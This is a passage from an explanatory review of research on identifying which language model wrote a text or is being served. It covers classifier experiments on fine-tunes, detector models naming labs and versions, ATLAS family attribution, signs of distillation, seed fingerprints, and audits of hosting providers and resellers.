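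### A fine-tune at seven strengths

The finest comparison was between a model and its light fine-tunes. Modarres and colleagues made these with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which learns a small correction to add to the original weights. The weights at strength α are

W(α) = W₀ + αΔW

where W₀ stands for the original weights and ΔW for the learned correction. At α = 0 the model is unchanged, and at α = 1 it has the whole correction. The researchers tried seven strengths between 0.05 and 1.

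They did this with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. For each model, they learned one correction from 1,200 worked examples in GSM8K, a set of school-level math problems, and another from MATH, which has harder problems. The variants then answered the same 799 general prompts as the other models. The researchers compared the answers at each correction strength with the original model's answers and with those at the next lower strength.

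Using wording alone, and averaged over all strengths and both collections, the results were as follows:

| | Compared with the original model | Compared with the next lower strength |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.2% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.5% | 56.5% |

For Llama, the classifier could hardly tell neighbouring correction strengths apart, and the other kinds of evidence were no more than 52.5% accurate. But the classifier's accuracy against the original model rose steadily as the correction grew, because small changes that were each nearly undetectable in the text added up. Someone who compares each update only with the previous version could therefore miss a gradual change that a comparison with the original would reveal.

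Qwen3-8B changed more than Llama under the same training, but the experiment did not examine why. Training on mathematics changed how both models answered ordinary requests. Since the researchers held everything except the correction fixed, the difference must come from the weights, not the software that ran the models.

### Length, task and language

Longer texts are easier to attribute. Modarres and colleagues tested this on answers of at least 400 words. After paraphrase and normalisation, the classifier identified the right family about 22% of the time from 50 words at the beginning or middle, about 27% from 50 words at the end, and about 50% from the whole answer.

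The end of the text remained the most informative part no matter how many words the classifier was given. Sun and colleagues found openings especially informative, but they used unaltered text. Cutting off the first words removes stock openings, and a paraphraser is likely to replace whatever is left of them.

Distinguishing a model from a human takes less text. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) does this using a known model's own probabilities. For every model and kind of text tested, 75 tokens or fewer were enough to bring the detection score within two points of the score at 150 tokens. The amount needed still depended on the subject, and a model specialised in storytelling was harder to distinguish from people on factual text than on fiction or news.

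The task has a larger effect than the length. Modarres and colleagues trained a classifier on the three other groups of prompts and tested it on the 200 prompts they had designed for this purpose. The table gives its accuracy on all eight models and, for three of them, the share of answers it attributed correctly.

| Task | All eight models | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 4 Maverick | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
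| Argument and advice | 95.3% | 100% | 97.5% | 82.5% |
| Creative writing | 87.8% | 95.0% | 100% | 75.0% |
| Explanation | 84.7% | 97.5% | 97.5% | 67.5% |
| Combining four source notes | 39.4% | 100% | 90.0% | 15.0% |
| Rewriting a passage | 35.9% | 75.0% | 55.0% | 12.5% |

Scores on the last two tasks were probably low because the prompt supplies the content, which leaves a model fewer choices, as with the polished abstracts in *Beyond Via*. The averages for these tasks also hide large differences between models. On combining sources, the classifier did very well on Claude and Llama but was right only about a fifth of the time on the other six. Its 100% score on Claude doesn't prove that Claude's answers were unmistakable, because a classifier that names Claude whenever it is unsure would also catch every text by Claude. Each model's figure is based on only 40 answers.

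Some of the drop may have come from training the classifier on different prompts. When Modarres and colleagues left out each of the four prompt groups in turn and tested on it, accuracy averaged 75.5%, about six points below the 81.4% reached when the training prompts came from all four. That loss is far too small to explain the fall on rewriting and source synthesis. Subtracting the average answer to each prompt raised embedding accuracy on those two tasks to 48.8% and 53.1%, so the models' answers still differed in ways the ordinary classifier could not detect.

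Language made less difference, as long as the classifier was trained and tested in the same one. The researchers translated the prompts into Persian and Mandarin Chinese, and the eight models answered in those languages. Accuracy was 86.4% in Persian and 83.6% in Chinese. After paraphrase and normalisation, it was 66.5% and 67.3%, higher than the 55.9% for English. The study does not establish whether this was because GPT-4o mini rewrote the Persian and Chinese answers less thoroughly or because the models' habits were more distinct in those languages. A classifier trained in one of the three languages and tested in another averaged only 33.4% on the original answers, so most of what it had learned was specific to a language.

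### Why the losses exceed those in the earlier study

Sun and colleagues' accuracy on five assistants fell by 6.4 points after paraphrase, from 97.8% to 91.4%. In Modarres and colleagues' test, accuracy fell by 9.5 points after paraphrase alone and by 25.5 with surface normalisation as well. Most of the gap between 6.4 and 25.5 arises because Sun and colleagues didn't remove the formatting from their paraphrases, which leaves about three points to explain.

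Counting points of accuracy also makes the earlier loss look smaller than it was. If a text contains far more evidence than a classifier needs, a paraphraser can destroy much of it before accuracy falls. Measured by the proportional increase in errors, paraphrasing did more damage in the earlier study. Accuracy in Sun and colleagues' study began very close to 100%, and the error rate almost quadrupled, from 2.2% to 8.6%. In the later study, the error rate rose by about half, from 18.6% to 28.1%.

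Several differences between the experiments could have contributed to the lower scores and the larger drop. Sun and colleagues had over 15 times as many training answers per model, and their accuracy kept improving until they had about 10,000. They also used a stronger classifier, which scored almost ten points higher than their logistic regression on text without special characters. The later study had eight candidates instead of five, and a tenth of its prompts asked for rewriting or source synthesis, where even the original answers were hard to attribute.

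Both teams paraphrased the text with GPT-4o mini, but their prompts also differed. Sun and colleagues used a one-line request to paraphrase the text and keep its meaning. The later study used long instructions requiring new sentence structures, which probably produced more thorough rewriting. Nobody has changed these conditions one at a time, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

A simple classifier can be accurate. In *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, Armstrong (2026) used word frequencies and logistic regression to identify which of seven models had written a text about financial risk. With thousands of examples on this narrow subject, the classifier was 98.7% accurate. Its accuracy fell to 53.1% on paraphrases because it had trained only on original texts. A similar classifier, which used strings of characters and whose training included examples of the paraphrasing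 methods, scored over 99% on paraphrases.

Training on paraphrases can thus matter more than a classifier's sophistication. *When New Generators Arrive* (2026) similarly reports that a neural classifier's accuracy on text from five models fell from 89.6% to 26.4% after a paraphrasing program rewrote the text. Training the underlying network to withstand altered inputs raised accuracy only to 60.4%. An investigator who can train a classifier only on the models' original answers should therefore expect considerably lower accuracy than the 91.4% and 71.9% in the two larger studies.

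## Naming the lab, the family and the version

The classifiers in the last two sections learned from labelled answers by every candidate. A recent language model can also try to identify which model wrote a text without such training, using whatever its training text contained about other models' writing. In December 2026 Desai and colleagues measured how well this works. They gave five models one text at a time and asked which model had written it. The five, called detectors below, were Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

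The texts came from 34 models that 11 labs released between September 2024 and October 2026. At least two of the detectors, Sol and Argon, were also writers. Each model wrote 25 short stories, 25 news articles and 25 opinion pieces. For the news, it received only the topic and length of a real article from October 2026. The detectors had no candidate list, no web access and no samples of anyone's writing. Before answering, a detector had to list the features that pointed to a particular model, quote an example of each and explain its reasoning.

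Desai and colleagues scored each answer at three levels: the lab (Anthropic), the family (Claude Opus) and the exact model (Claude Opus 5.5). They use "family" for a single product line, which is much narrower than a family such as Llama or Claude, so their lab score is the one to compare with family scores from other studies.

| Detector | Lab, for texts by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | Lab, for texts by the other eight | Lab, all texts | Product line, all texts | Exact model, all texts |
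|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35.1% | 59.9% | 41.0% | 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% | 49.7% | 31.6% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% | 44.8% | 27.9% | 7.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 0.2% | 22.6% | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7% | 0.1% | 11.1% | 3.1% | 0.0% |

Every detector's accuracy fell at each step from lab to product line to version. When Fable 5.2 identified the right lab, it also identified the right product line about two times in three. When it identified the right product line, it also identified the right version only about one time in four.

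Fable 5.2 named the right lab for 59.9% of texts overall. It was almost always right when the text came from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, but only 35.1% of the time for the other eight labs. The overall figure therefore depends on the mix of models tested, and the scores imply that about 13 of the 34 came from the three large labs.

An open question like this has no fixed chance accuracy, but a detector can get some answers right by always naming the same lab. If the three large labs had written equal numbers of texts, answering "OpenAI" every time would be right for a third of them. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did no better, at 28.7%, and both it and Sol mostly answered OpenAI or Anthropic. Sol's low score is surprising because, in another part of the study, it was about as good as Fable 5.2 at telling machine prose from human prose (93.4% against 94.4%). Identifying which model wrote a text evidently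 takes a different skill from detecting that a machine wrote it.

The detectors Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Argon gave similar explanations of what distinguishes the large labs. They said that GPT's texts hedge their claims, point out gaps in the evidence instead of filling them with invented details, and often use aphorisms. Claude's texts treat opposing views fairly, have a dry wit and end quietly. Gemini's pile up adjectives and stock phrases, and its news articles contain made-up sources and quotations. GPT also uses curly quotation marks and leaves out the comma before the last item in a list, while Gemini mixes curly and straight quotation marks and Claude puts spaces around its dashes.

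These explanations are only suggestive, because a model's stated reasons may not be what determined its answer. If the explanations are right, some of the evidence is in a text's content, such as invented quotations, and would remain after someone stripped the punctuation or changed the wording. Desai and colleagues found that content can also be used to identify human authors, even after an AI has rewritten their text.

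### Time since release

Detectors were much more likely to name the exact model when it had been public for longer. Fable 5.2 named the right model for 64% of the texts by the three models released before mid-2025, but for only one of the 1,792 texts by the 24 models released in 2026. Its overall score implies that it was right for roughly a quarter of the texts by the seven models released in between. Opus 5.5 named the right model for about half of the texts by the three oldest models and for none of the texts by the 2026 models.

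Without a candidate list, a detector can hardly name a model that its training text never mentioned. Fable 5.2 came out in November 2026, but its knowledge ends in June, so it could not have learned the names of models released over the summer. This can't be the whole explanation, since some of the 24 models had presumably been public for months by June. A detector probably also needs many examples of a model's writing labeled with that model's name, and these accumulate slowly as people post and discuss the model's answers.

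Results for human authors support this explanation. Opus 5.5 named the writer for 92% of stories by authors it had rated as very familiar, and for none of the 91 stories by authors it had rated as unknown.

When the three best detectors missed the exact model, they usually named an older one from the same lab. Opus 5.5 could recognise the labs behind Sol and Argon, although both came out after it. A lab's style therefore seems to change slowly enough for a detector to recognise it in a new release. The detector may then give a version name it has already learned.

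Recent versions may write differently even when a detector fails to name them. Modarres and colleagues could tell two releases of Mistral Small apart 94.4% of the time, because their classifier had trained on labelled answers from both. A detector without such samples could fail on the same pair even if it detected every difference, because it would have no information about which habits belonged to which release.

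*What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* shows how much labelled samples help. It covers 16 open models from the DeepSeek, Llama, Qwen and OpenAI's GPT-OSS families. Each model wrote 16,000 texts from openings that suggest no topic, such as "Actually," or a row of punctuation marks. The researchers left out the chat template, the markers that normally tell a model it is answering a user. They trained a classifier on 80% of the texts and tested it on the rest.

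The classifier identified the right family 80.4% of the time and the right model 49.6% of the time, where guessing the model would give about 6%. So when it had the right family, it also had the right model about 62% of the time. When Fable 5.2 named the right lab, it named the exact model only 18% of the time. The comparison is rough, since the models and texts were different, but it suggests that a text often contains more evidence about the version than a detector can use without samples.

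Most of the classifier's mistakes were between models that differ only in size, partly because the evidence in this experiment was largely the topics the models chose. When given no topic, GPT-OSS produced programming or mathematics more than half the time, while Llama wrote more fiction, DeepSeek more religious text and Qwen many multiple-choice questions. Models in the same family mostly shared these preferences. On a scale where 1 means an identical spread of topics, the two sizes of GPT-OSS scored 0.94. In ordinary use the prompt sets the topic, so a monitor would seldom see these preferences.

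### From an old version to a new one

A classifier trained on one version of a family would save an investigator time and money if it could also recognise the next.

*Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints* reported an encouraging early result. The researchers trained detectors to tell one model's texts from human writing, then tested them on other models. On average, the share of machine texts the detectors caught fell by 1 percentage point for a model from the same family, even when the kind of text was new, and by 62 points for a model from another family. The researchers wrote that Flan-T5 sounds like T5 whether it is producing news or fan fiction.

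These detectors had an easier task than attribution because they only had to classify a relative's text as closer to the first model's writing than to a person's, without comparing it with text from rival families. Many of the relatives were also different sizes of the same generation, such as the LLaMA models with 13 billion and 65 billion weights, whereas a new generation may have quite different training data. Even among these older models, the resemblance varied. The LLaMA sizes used parts of speech in almost the same proportions, while the sizes of Meta's earlier OPT model differed more.

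Results for program code are much worse. *AICD Bench* (Orel, Azizov and colleagues, 2026) tested how well classifiers could sort code by 77 models into 11 families, with human code as a twelfth class. The classifiers' average F1 score was 0.149 for models seen in training and 0.046 for new models from the same families. Random guessing scored 0.057 on the whole test. Many of the classifiers were weak, so the average understates what is possible, but the best scored only 0.328 overall.

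That classifier recognised OpenAI's code 81% of the time, probably because the family contained only GPT-4o and its mini version. It often mistook code by Google's Gemini for code by Gemma, Google's family of open models. Orel and colleagues attribute this to shared design and training. The test counted Gemini and Gemma as separate families even though the code they write was not clearly different.

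### How ATLAS compares families

Ko and colleagues designed ATLAS for model versions missing from the training data. An ordinary classifier learns whatever separates its training texts most easily. If GPT's most obvious habit disappears in the next release, a classifier that relies on it will fail. ATLAS instead learns to predict each family's writing as a whole, so it can still use the habits that remain.

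It starts with a single language model, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights, and leaves those weights unchanged. For each family *k* it learns a small correction of the LoRA kind:

W_k = W + B_k A

where W stands for the original weights, A is a set of numbers that all families share, and B_k belongs to family *k* alone. It also learns a short code for each family, which it places before the text. The additions for all five families together amount to 0.33% of the model's size.

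ATLAS trains the correction for each family, such as GPT or Claude, only to predict the next token in that family's texts. It is never trained to tell two families apart.

To attribute a text, ATLAS runs it through the model once with each family's correction. This gives every token one probability per family. The obvious next step would be to average the logarithms of these probabilities and choose the family with the highest average. But a single very improbable token can then decide the result. ATLAS avoids this by giving each token *t* a score for family *k* that can't exceed 1:

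r_k(*t*) = the product, over every other family *j*, of min(p_k(*t*) / p_j(*t*), 1)^(1/T)

Here p_k(*t*) is the probability of the token under family *k*'s correction. The score is 1 if no other family makes the token more probable, and it approaches 0 as other families make it more probable than *k* does. T sets how strict the cap is. At T = 1 an extreme token counts for little more than a moderately unusual one, and larger values of T give extreme tokens more weight. ATLAS averages the score over all the tokens and over T = 1, 2, 4 and 8, then names the family with the highest average.

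Suppose there are only two families, and one token in a text is 10,000 times more probable under family A than under family B. Every other token is 1.1 times more probable under B. If ATLAS averaged logarithms, it would take 97 of these other tokens to outweigh the one that favours A. With the cap, it takes only 21. A rare name or a typing error is therefore much less likely to determine the answer.

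Ko and colleagues tested the cap in a single run. On later versions of the five families, the method was 78.2% accurate with plain averages and 82.8% with capped scores. The best ordinary classifier reached 72.0%, so most of the improvement came from learning to predict each family's writing.

### How well it recognises later versions

For these tests the researchers built a benchmark, MAABench, from four versions of each of five model families. They trained ATLAS on the oldest version of each family: GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the January 2025 release of Mistral Small, and Llama 3 70B. They used the three later versions, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Opus 5 and Llama 4 Scout, only for testing.

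All the models wrote news articles, encyclopedia entries, research abstracts and product reviews from the same headlines, titles or product details. For a harder test, they also wrote patent abstracts and forum questions, with prompts asking them to write as a patent specialist or a forum member. Each text had to be continuous prose of 90 to 220 words, without headings, lists or other formatting. This removed almost all the layout evidence that was so informative in the earlier studies. Mistral's texts averaged 162 words and Claude's 199.

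With five families, chance accuracy is 20%. The table compares ATLAS with the kind of classifier that Sun and colleagues used.

| Test texts | Classifier of Sun and colleagues | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| Versions and kinds of text used in training | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Same versions, new kinds of text | 95.0% | 98.0% |
| Later versions, same kinds of text | 72.0% | 84.3% |
| Later versions, new kinds of text | 65.3% | 74.3% |

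The two methods performed almost equally well on familiar versions, so testing only on those would have given no reason to prefer ATLAS. Its advantage was largest on later versions. ATLAS's accuracy fell by 15.4 points on new versions, by only 1.8 on new kinds of text, and by 25.5 when both were new, which is well above 17.2, the sum of the separate drops. Some of the habits that identify a family in a later version are apparently specific to the kinds of text in the training set.

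An investigator doesn't need much training material to identify a model's family. With 1,000 texts from each family instead of about 30,000, ATLAS still reached 80.1% on later versions and 67.2% when the kinds of text were also new.

On an older benchmark, OpenTuringBench, ATLAS scored 95.7% on texts unlike its training data, and the next best method scored 62.2%. ATLAS scored only 41.9% on one of four variations of the ordinary test, though every other method did worse.

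A score of 84.3% means that ATLAS gave the wrong family for about one text in six. If these errors were spread evenly, a majority vote over a few dozen texts would almost always be right. But many of them could come from a single release that departs from its family's style. ATLAS would then assign most of that release's texts to the wrong family, and collecting more of them would only make the wrong answer look more certain.

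Like an ordinary classifier, ATLAS works from a closed list of candidates. Ko and colleagues list the extension to unseen families as future work.

### Students that resemble their teachers

Attribution becomes harder when one lab's model has been trained on answers from another lab's model. Sun and colleagues trained two base models this way, using ChatGPT dialogues.

Ko and colleagues examined six publicly available student models whose developers had named the teacher, two each for GPT, Claude and Gemini. For this test, they trained ATLAS on those three families alone and used averages instead of capped scores. They subtracted the unadapted Qwen model's score for the same text, then used texts by Mistral and Llama to adjust the result so that no family would score higher merely because its correction suited all machine writing.

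ATLAS attributed most of the texts from each of the six students to the right teacher. Picking one of the three teachers at random for each student would get all six right about once in 729 attempts. The two students of GPT had different base models, one from the Qwen family and one from the Llama family, so their resemblance came from what they had learned from GPT.

The share of texts attributed to the right teacher ranged from 63.3% to 93.6%, so a single text can be attributed to the wrong one even when the student has a known teacher.

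The researchers then tried seven recent products whose developers had not named any teacher. For each of four products, ATLAS attributed most of the texts to a single family. It assigned 93.8% of MiniMax-M2.7 Turbo's texts, 85.2% of Kimi K2.6's and 84.7% of GLM 5.2's to Claude, and 90.6% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's to GPT. These shares are as high as those of the known students, but nobody outside the companies can check whether the attributions are correct.

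Desai and colleagues saw a similar pattern without training a classifier. Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Argon each attributed to Claude at least 89% of the texts by each of two Chinese models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3. They attributed most texts by xAI's Grok 4.7, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max and two recent MiniMax models to GPT.

These answers fit the public reports of distillation that Desai and colleagues review. Anthropic has accused Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Alibaba of distilling Claude. A US government advisory says that Alibaba and MiniMax distilled GPT-5, and Elon Musk testified in court that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models. The reports differ in weight, because Musk was speaking about his own company whereas Anthropic was accusing competitors.

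### Inherited style or a default answer

A detector might also answer "Claude" because it doesn't recognise the writer and defaults to a lab whose name and style were common in its training text. The share of texts it attributes to Claude isn't enough to tell this apart from a real resemblance. Opus 5.5 attributed 88% of the texts by Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 to Claude, and Argon attributed 93%. Both attributed nearly all of Kimi K3's texts to Claude.

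To separate the two explanations, Desai and colleagues looked at the features the detectors had listed. They found those that a detector mentioned much more often for genuine Claude texts than for any other lab's, then counted how often the same features came up in texts the detector had wrongly attributed to Claude.

For most of the open models in the study, the detectors mentioned few of the traits they had found in Claude's texts, so "Claude" was mainly a default answer. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 were the exceptions. All three detectors noted that these models had the same dry wit as Claude. Opus 5.5 also noted closing quotations and endings that return to the opening, and Argon noted spaced dashes and asides in parentheses. The detectors mentioned all of these traits far less often for earlier Kimi and GLM models.

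Opus 5.5 and Argon also usually misidentified Kimi K2 as Claude, but they listed far fewer of Claude's habits for it. This makes it less likely that detectors report those habits just because they are inclined to answer "Claude".

Fable 5.2 provides further evidence, because it could recognise earlier Moonshot models. It named Moonshot for 93% of Kimi K2.5's texts and 77% of Kimi K2.6's, but attributed nearly all of K3's to Claude. If K3 had kept its predecessors' style, Fable 5.2 should have been able to name Moonshot again, as it did with new releases from the large labs, so something in the writing must have changed. Desai and colleagues also measured the texts' style without using a detector and found the same shifts, which remained after they had removed the dense style that recent models from many labs share.

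To avoid assigning every text to one of the three families, ATLAS rejects a text if none of the families' corrections predicts it better than the unadapted Qwen model does. It rejected 68.2% and 74.6% of the texts by two models with no reported link to GPT, Claude or Gemini. The rejection rate was between 0.6% and 30.2% for the six known students and at most 0.4% for the seven recent products.

The low rate for the recent products is weaker evidence than it looks because the two comparison models, Falcon3-7B and Granite 3.0 8B, are small and fairly old. A correction trained on any modern assistant may predict the writing of all modern assistants better than the unadapted model does, whether or not one learned from another. A better comparison would use a recent, capable model known not to have learned from any of the three families, but such a model may be hard to find.

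The two studies also got different results for Kimi K2.6. ATLAS assigned it to Claude, while Fable 5.2 usually assigned it to Moonshot. Both results can be correct, because ATLAS's only options were GPT, Claude and Gemini. K2.6 may resemble Claude the most of those three and still have a recognisable style of its own.

The competitor that a lab's models resemble can also change between releases. ATLAS assigned MiniMax-M2.7 Turbo to Claude, but the detectors assigned the later MiniMax M3 to GPT. In *Beyond Via*, a classifier distinguished abstracts polished by DeepSeek V3 from those polished by Claude 3 Haiku with 93.4% accuracy. Accuracy was only 70.9% for the newer DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5. With all four labs as candidates, accuracy fell from 78.6% on the older versions to 63.0% on the newer ones.

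Newer models tended to change the abstracts less, which leaves fewer traces. This can't be the only reason for the lower scores, because accuracy in telling DeepSeek from Gemini rose from 76.9% to 83.8% over the same period. DeepSeek's writing may have moved closer to Claude's, though the resemblance alone can't show why.

The evidence for an inherited style is therefore good for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, but poor for most of the other open models that detectors mistake for Claude. Whether or not the style is inherited, the answer "Claude" is less informative than the 99.8% in the first table suggests. That figure means Fable 5.2 rarely misses a text by one of the three large labs, but it doesn't measure how often the answer "Claude" is right. If half of a collection of texts came from Claude and half from Kimi K3, Fable 5.2 would attribute nearly all of them to Claude and be right only slightly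 more than half the time.

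## Models that are almost or exactly the same

Some models have even more in common than a student and its teacher, which still differ in size, data or developer. A developer can train two models with the same recipe and change only the random seed, two companies can host the same weights, and one company can run thousands of identical copies. A single text is then little or no evidence of its source, and an investigator has to rely on large collections of text.

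### One recipe, several seeds

Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, tested whether a classifier could tell apart models produced by repeated runs of nearly the same training. They trained the models from scratch on the same 100 billion tokens of web text. Each model then continued the openings of a million web pages, writing up to 512 tokens for each.

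The comparisons used two classifiers, both given only the text. One was a logistic regression on the counts of words and word pieces, and the other was DeBERTa, a pretrained language model that also takes word order into account. Each comparison involved three models, so chance accuracy is 33.3%.

| What differed between the three models | Word counts | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Size (0.5, 1 and 3 billion weights) | 39.0% | 55.6% |
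| Learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) | 39.4% | 49.4% |
| Weight decay (how strongly training pulls weights towards zero) | 37.9% | 43.0% |
| Seed (starting weights and order of the training texts) | 44.5% | 46.1% |
| Starting weights only | 38.0% | 39.9% |

With 10,000 test texts, guessing would rarely score more than one point above or below 33.3%, so even the lowest of these scores reflects a real difference. But the differences are small. By comparison, DeBERTa scored 85.0% on six models from different developers, where chance is 16.7%.

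When the seed changed, a word-count classifier was almost as accurate as DeBERTa, so most of the detectable difference was in how often each model used particular words. The order of the training texts seems to matter more than the starting weights. Changing only the order gave about the same word-count accuracy as changing both, while changing only the starting weights gave 38.0%.

Suzuki and colleagues also trained models on a trillion tokens and tested them at six points. The models became harder to tell apart as training went on, whether they had different starting weights or had seen the data in a different order. But later fine-tuning can introduce new differences. When the researchers fine-tuned three copies of one pretrained model on the same instructions in different orders, DeBERTa identified the right copy 40.3% of the time.

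A model's internals keep a more lasting trace of the seed. *SeedPrints* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that random starting weights give a model weak biases that remain detectable throughout training. A follow-up, *Transformers Are Born Biased* (Li, Tong and colleagues, 2026), examined where these biases come from. It tested an untrained model with 1.2 billion weights and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens on 10,000 random token sequences. With one seed, a single token was the top prediction for up to 10.2% of the sequences, and a different token was the most common top prediction with another seed. An untrained network's layers push its internal representations of all inputs in a common direction, which the random starting weights determine.

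To test whether two models share an origin, Tong and colleagues give both the same random inputs and record the values each computes in its final layer. They find the positions in that layer where both models have unusually low averages. For each of these positions, they rank the inputs by the value each model computes there and measure how well the two rankings agree. If the agreement is clearly better than between two sets of random numbers, they conclude that the models share an origin.

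They tried this on four small models trained on the same texts in the same order, each from a different seed. The test linked every model to its own starting weights, with p-values below 0.01, and found no link in the four mismatched pairs they tried. It also identified a model after further training on code, where four other methods that compare models' weights or internal representations failed. The underlying agreement is tiny, however. In one example, the average rank correlation was about 0.006, where 1 is perfect agreement.

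This test requires access to a model's internal numbers and the ability to feed it inputs that are not text, so someone who sees only the model's messages cannot use it. Suzuki and colleagues found that differences fade, which is compatible with this trace persisting, because a correlation of 0.006 can remain in the final layer while having almost no effect on which words appear.

### One set of weights, several services

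When several companies host the same open model, its weights should be identical everywhere, but a company can change how it stores or runs them. Gao and colleagues designed their equality test to detect such changes.

The auditor first chooses some prompts. Gao and colleagues mostly used sets of 25, each the opening of a Wikipedia article in one of five languages. The auditor then collects several completions of each prompt from a trusted copy of the model and the same number from the service. For any two completions of the same prompt, the similarity is the number of positions at which they have the same token, rescaled so that length doesn't matter. The test statistic is

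M = S(trusted, trusted) + S(service, service) − 2 × S(trusted, service)

where each S is the average similarity between completions from the two sources named. If the service runs the original model unchanged, its completions resemble the trusted ones as much as they resemble each other, and M is close to zero. If the service has changed the model, similarity between the sources is lower than similarity within them, and M rises.

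M will rarely be zero even for an honest service, because the completions are random. To see how large M can get by chance, the auditor draws both sets from the trusted copy and calculates M, repeating this a thousand times. If the service's M is higher than 95% of these values, the auditor rejects the hypothesis that the two sources are the same. An honest service therefore has a 5% chance of being wrongly flagged.

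A test's power is the probability that it detects a real difference. With ten completions per prompt, or 250 from each source, the test had a median power of 77.4% across versions of five models that had lower precision or a watermark. Power was much lower when the only change was from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers, which are commonly used to run models. The test also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 examples, even when the model was fine-tuned on code and tested on Wikipedia.

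Gao and colleagues also tested for complete replacement of one model by another, comparing characters rather than tokens because different models divide text into different tokens. Power was 100% except between members of the Llama family, and was 75% for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. A classifier trained on both models would need fewer texts because it could learn how those two differ, whereas the equality test has to work for any replacement, including one the auditor has never seen.

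In the summer of 2024, researchers audited 31 endpoints, each a Llama model offered by a particular company. Eleven produced outputs that differed from those of Meta's published weights at both precisions the researchers considered acceptable. Every Perplexity endpoint failed, and the outputs of its Llama 3 8B were about as far from those of Meta's version as GPT-3.5 Turbo's were. Each audit cost less than a dollar. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The researchers disclose this connection in their paper and state that they shared no results with any of the companies before publication.

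A failed test doesn't prove a company has cheated. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) compared one open model across several providers and could distinguish 14 of 15 pairs. They attribute the differences to precision and to the low-level software that runs the model. A sensitive enough test will therefore flag almost every provider, including honest ones.

Newer tests are designed to allow for this. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats the honest case as a range of legitimate ways to serve a model, and its method kept false alarms within its limit on all 26 ordinary honest endpoints tested. The auditor has to score the answers on a local machine, as in the rank-based uniformity test, which *DiFR* (2025) describes as checking where the service's tokens rank among a local model's probabilities. An auditor can do this for Llama but not for a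 closed model such as GPT-5, for which the only reference is the official service.

### Resellers of closed models

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited unofficial resellers, which offer closed models at a discount or in countries where the developer does not sell them. They found 17 such services in the code of 187 research papers and examined three in detail, covering eight models on each.

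To identify the models, they used *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024), which sends a few carefully chosen questions to a service and compares the answers with those of known models. Asking a model for its name is unreliable. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini answered that it was GPT-4, and a version of Google's Gemma answered that it was GPT-3.

At 11 of the 24 endpoints, LLMmap identified a different model from the one on sale. In four of these mismatches, the identified model came from a different developer. At two resellers, for example, the model sold as "GPT-5" most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model from China. The other seven mismatches were between close relatives. In two of them, customers who had requested DeepSeek's reasoning model seemed to get its ordinary chat model. In four others, LLMmap identified a larger or newer relative, such as GPT-5 when GPT-5 mini was on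 sale. A reseller trying to save money has little reason to make that change. The reseller may have used whatever model it had available, or LLMmap may have misidentified the model.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues checked both methods on endpoints whose true model they knew. LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions. The equality test wrongly flagged 4.7% and missed 18.7%. These rates are too low to explain 11 mismatches, but the check covered only three advertised models and three substitutions, so they may not apply to every pair of related models.

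A correct identification also doesn't guarantee normal behaviour. LLMmap identified the model at all three resellers as Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the model's accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37% there, compared with 83.8% through Google's own service. The published measurements aren't enough to tell whether the resellers ran the right model with different settings or instructions, or whether LLMmap was wrong all three times.

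Some audits test knowledge instead of style. *KBF* (2026) uses questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, where a cheaper model tends to give different answers. On 16 commercial endpoints, it detected all 155 substitutions that made economic sense and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself.

### Identical weights, different instructions

Apart from tiny numerical differences between machines, any difference between the writing of two instances of the same model has to come from the prompt, the earlier conversation or the sampling settings. A common source is the system prompt, the instructions an operator places before a conversation, which may give the model a role, tone or persona. Pasquini and colleagues want to recognise a model whatever its system prompt, so they look for questions that different models answer differently but a single model answers consistently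 under many system prompts and sampling settings. With eight questions, their tool, LLMmap, identified the correct model version out of 42 more than 95% of the time. A model can therefore remain recognisable when its instructions change, at least from its answers to well-chosen questions, but an investigator who has only ordinary messages cannot choose the questions.

In *FLIPS*, Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues (2026) tried to detect the differences that LLMmap ignores. They wanted to help regulators, who may approve a model with one system prompt and later need to know whether a company has deployed it with another. They ran each of 25 open models at four temperatures without a system prompt, then with four system prompts. Two of these prompts were known to make models safer or more harmful, and the other two gave them a conservative or liberal persona. They also included some versions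 with lower precision or with refusals removed, for a total of 237 configurations.

The method prompts a model to write a random sequence using only two words, such as "car" and "sun", and calculates 57 statistics of the result. Language models, like people, are bad at producing random sequences. A model choosing at random would give the two words nearly equal probabilities at each step, but for most word pairs this happened less than a quarter of the time. The next word depends mostly on the model's own pattern, which changes with the instruction or temperature.

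From 32 sequences, the method identified the right configuration 77% of the time. A method that always recognised the model but guessed its configuration would score about 11%. An adapted version of LLMmap reached 33% at most. So different configurations of a single model can often be told apart by their output, at least in this artificial task. The 77% covers instructions, temperature and precision together, and it doesn't measure how far a persona alone changes ordinary prose.

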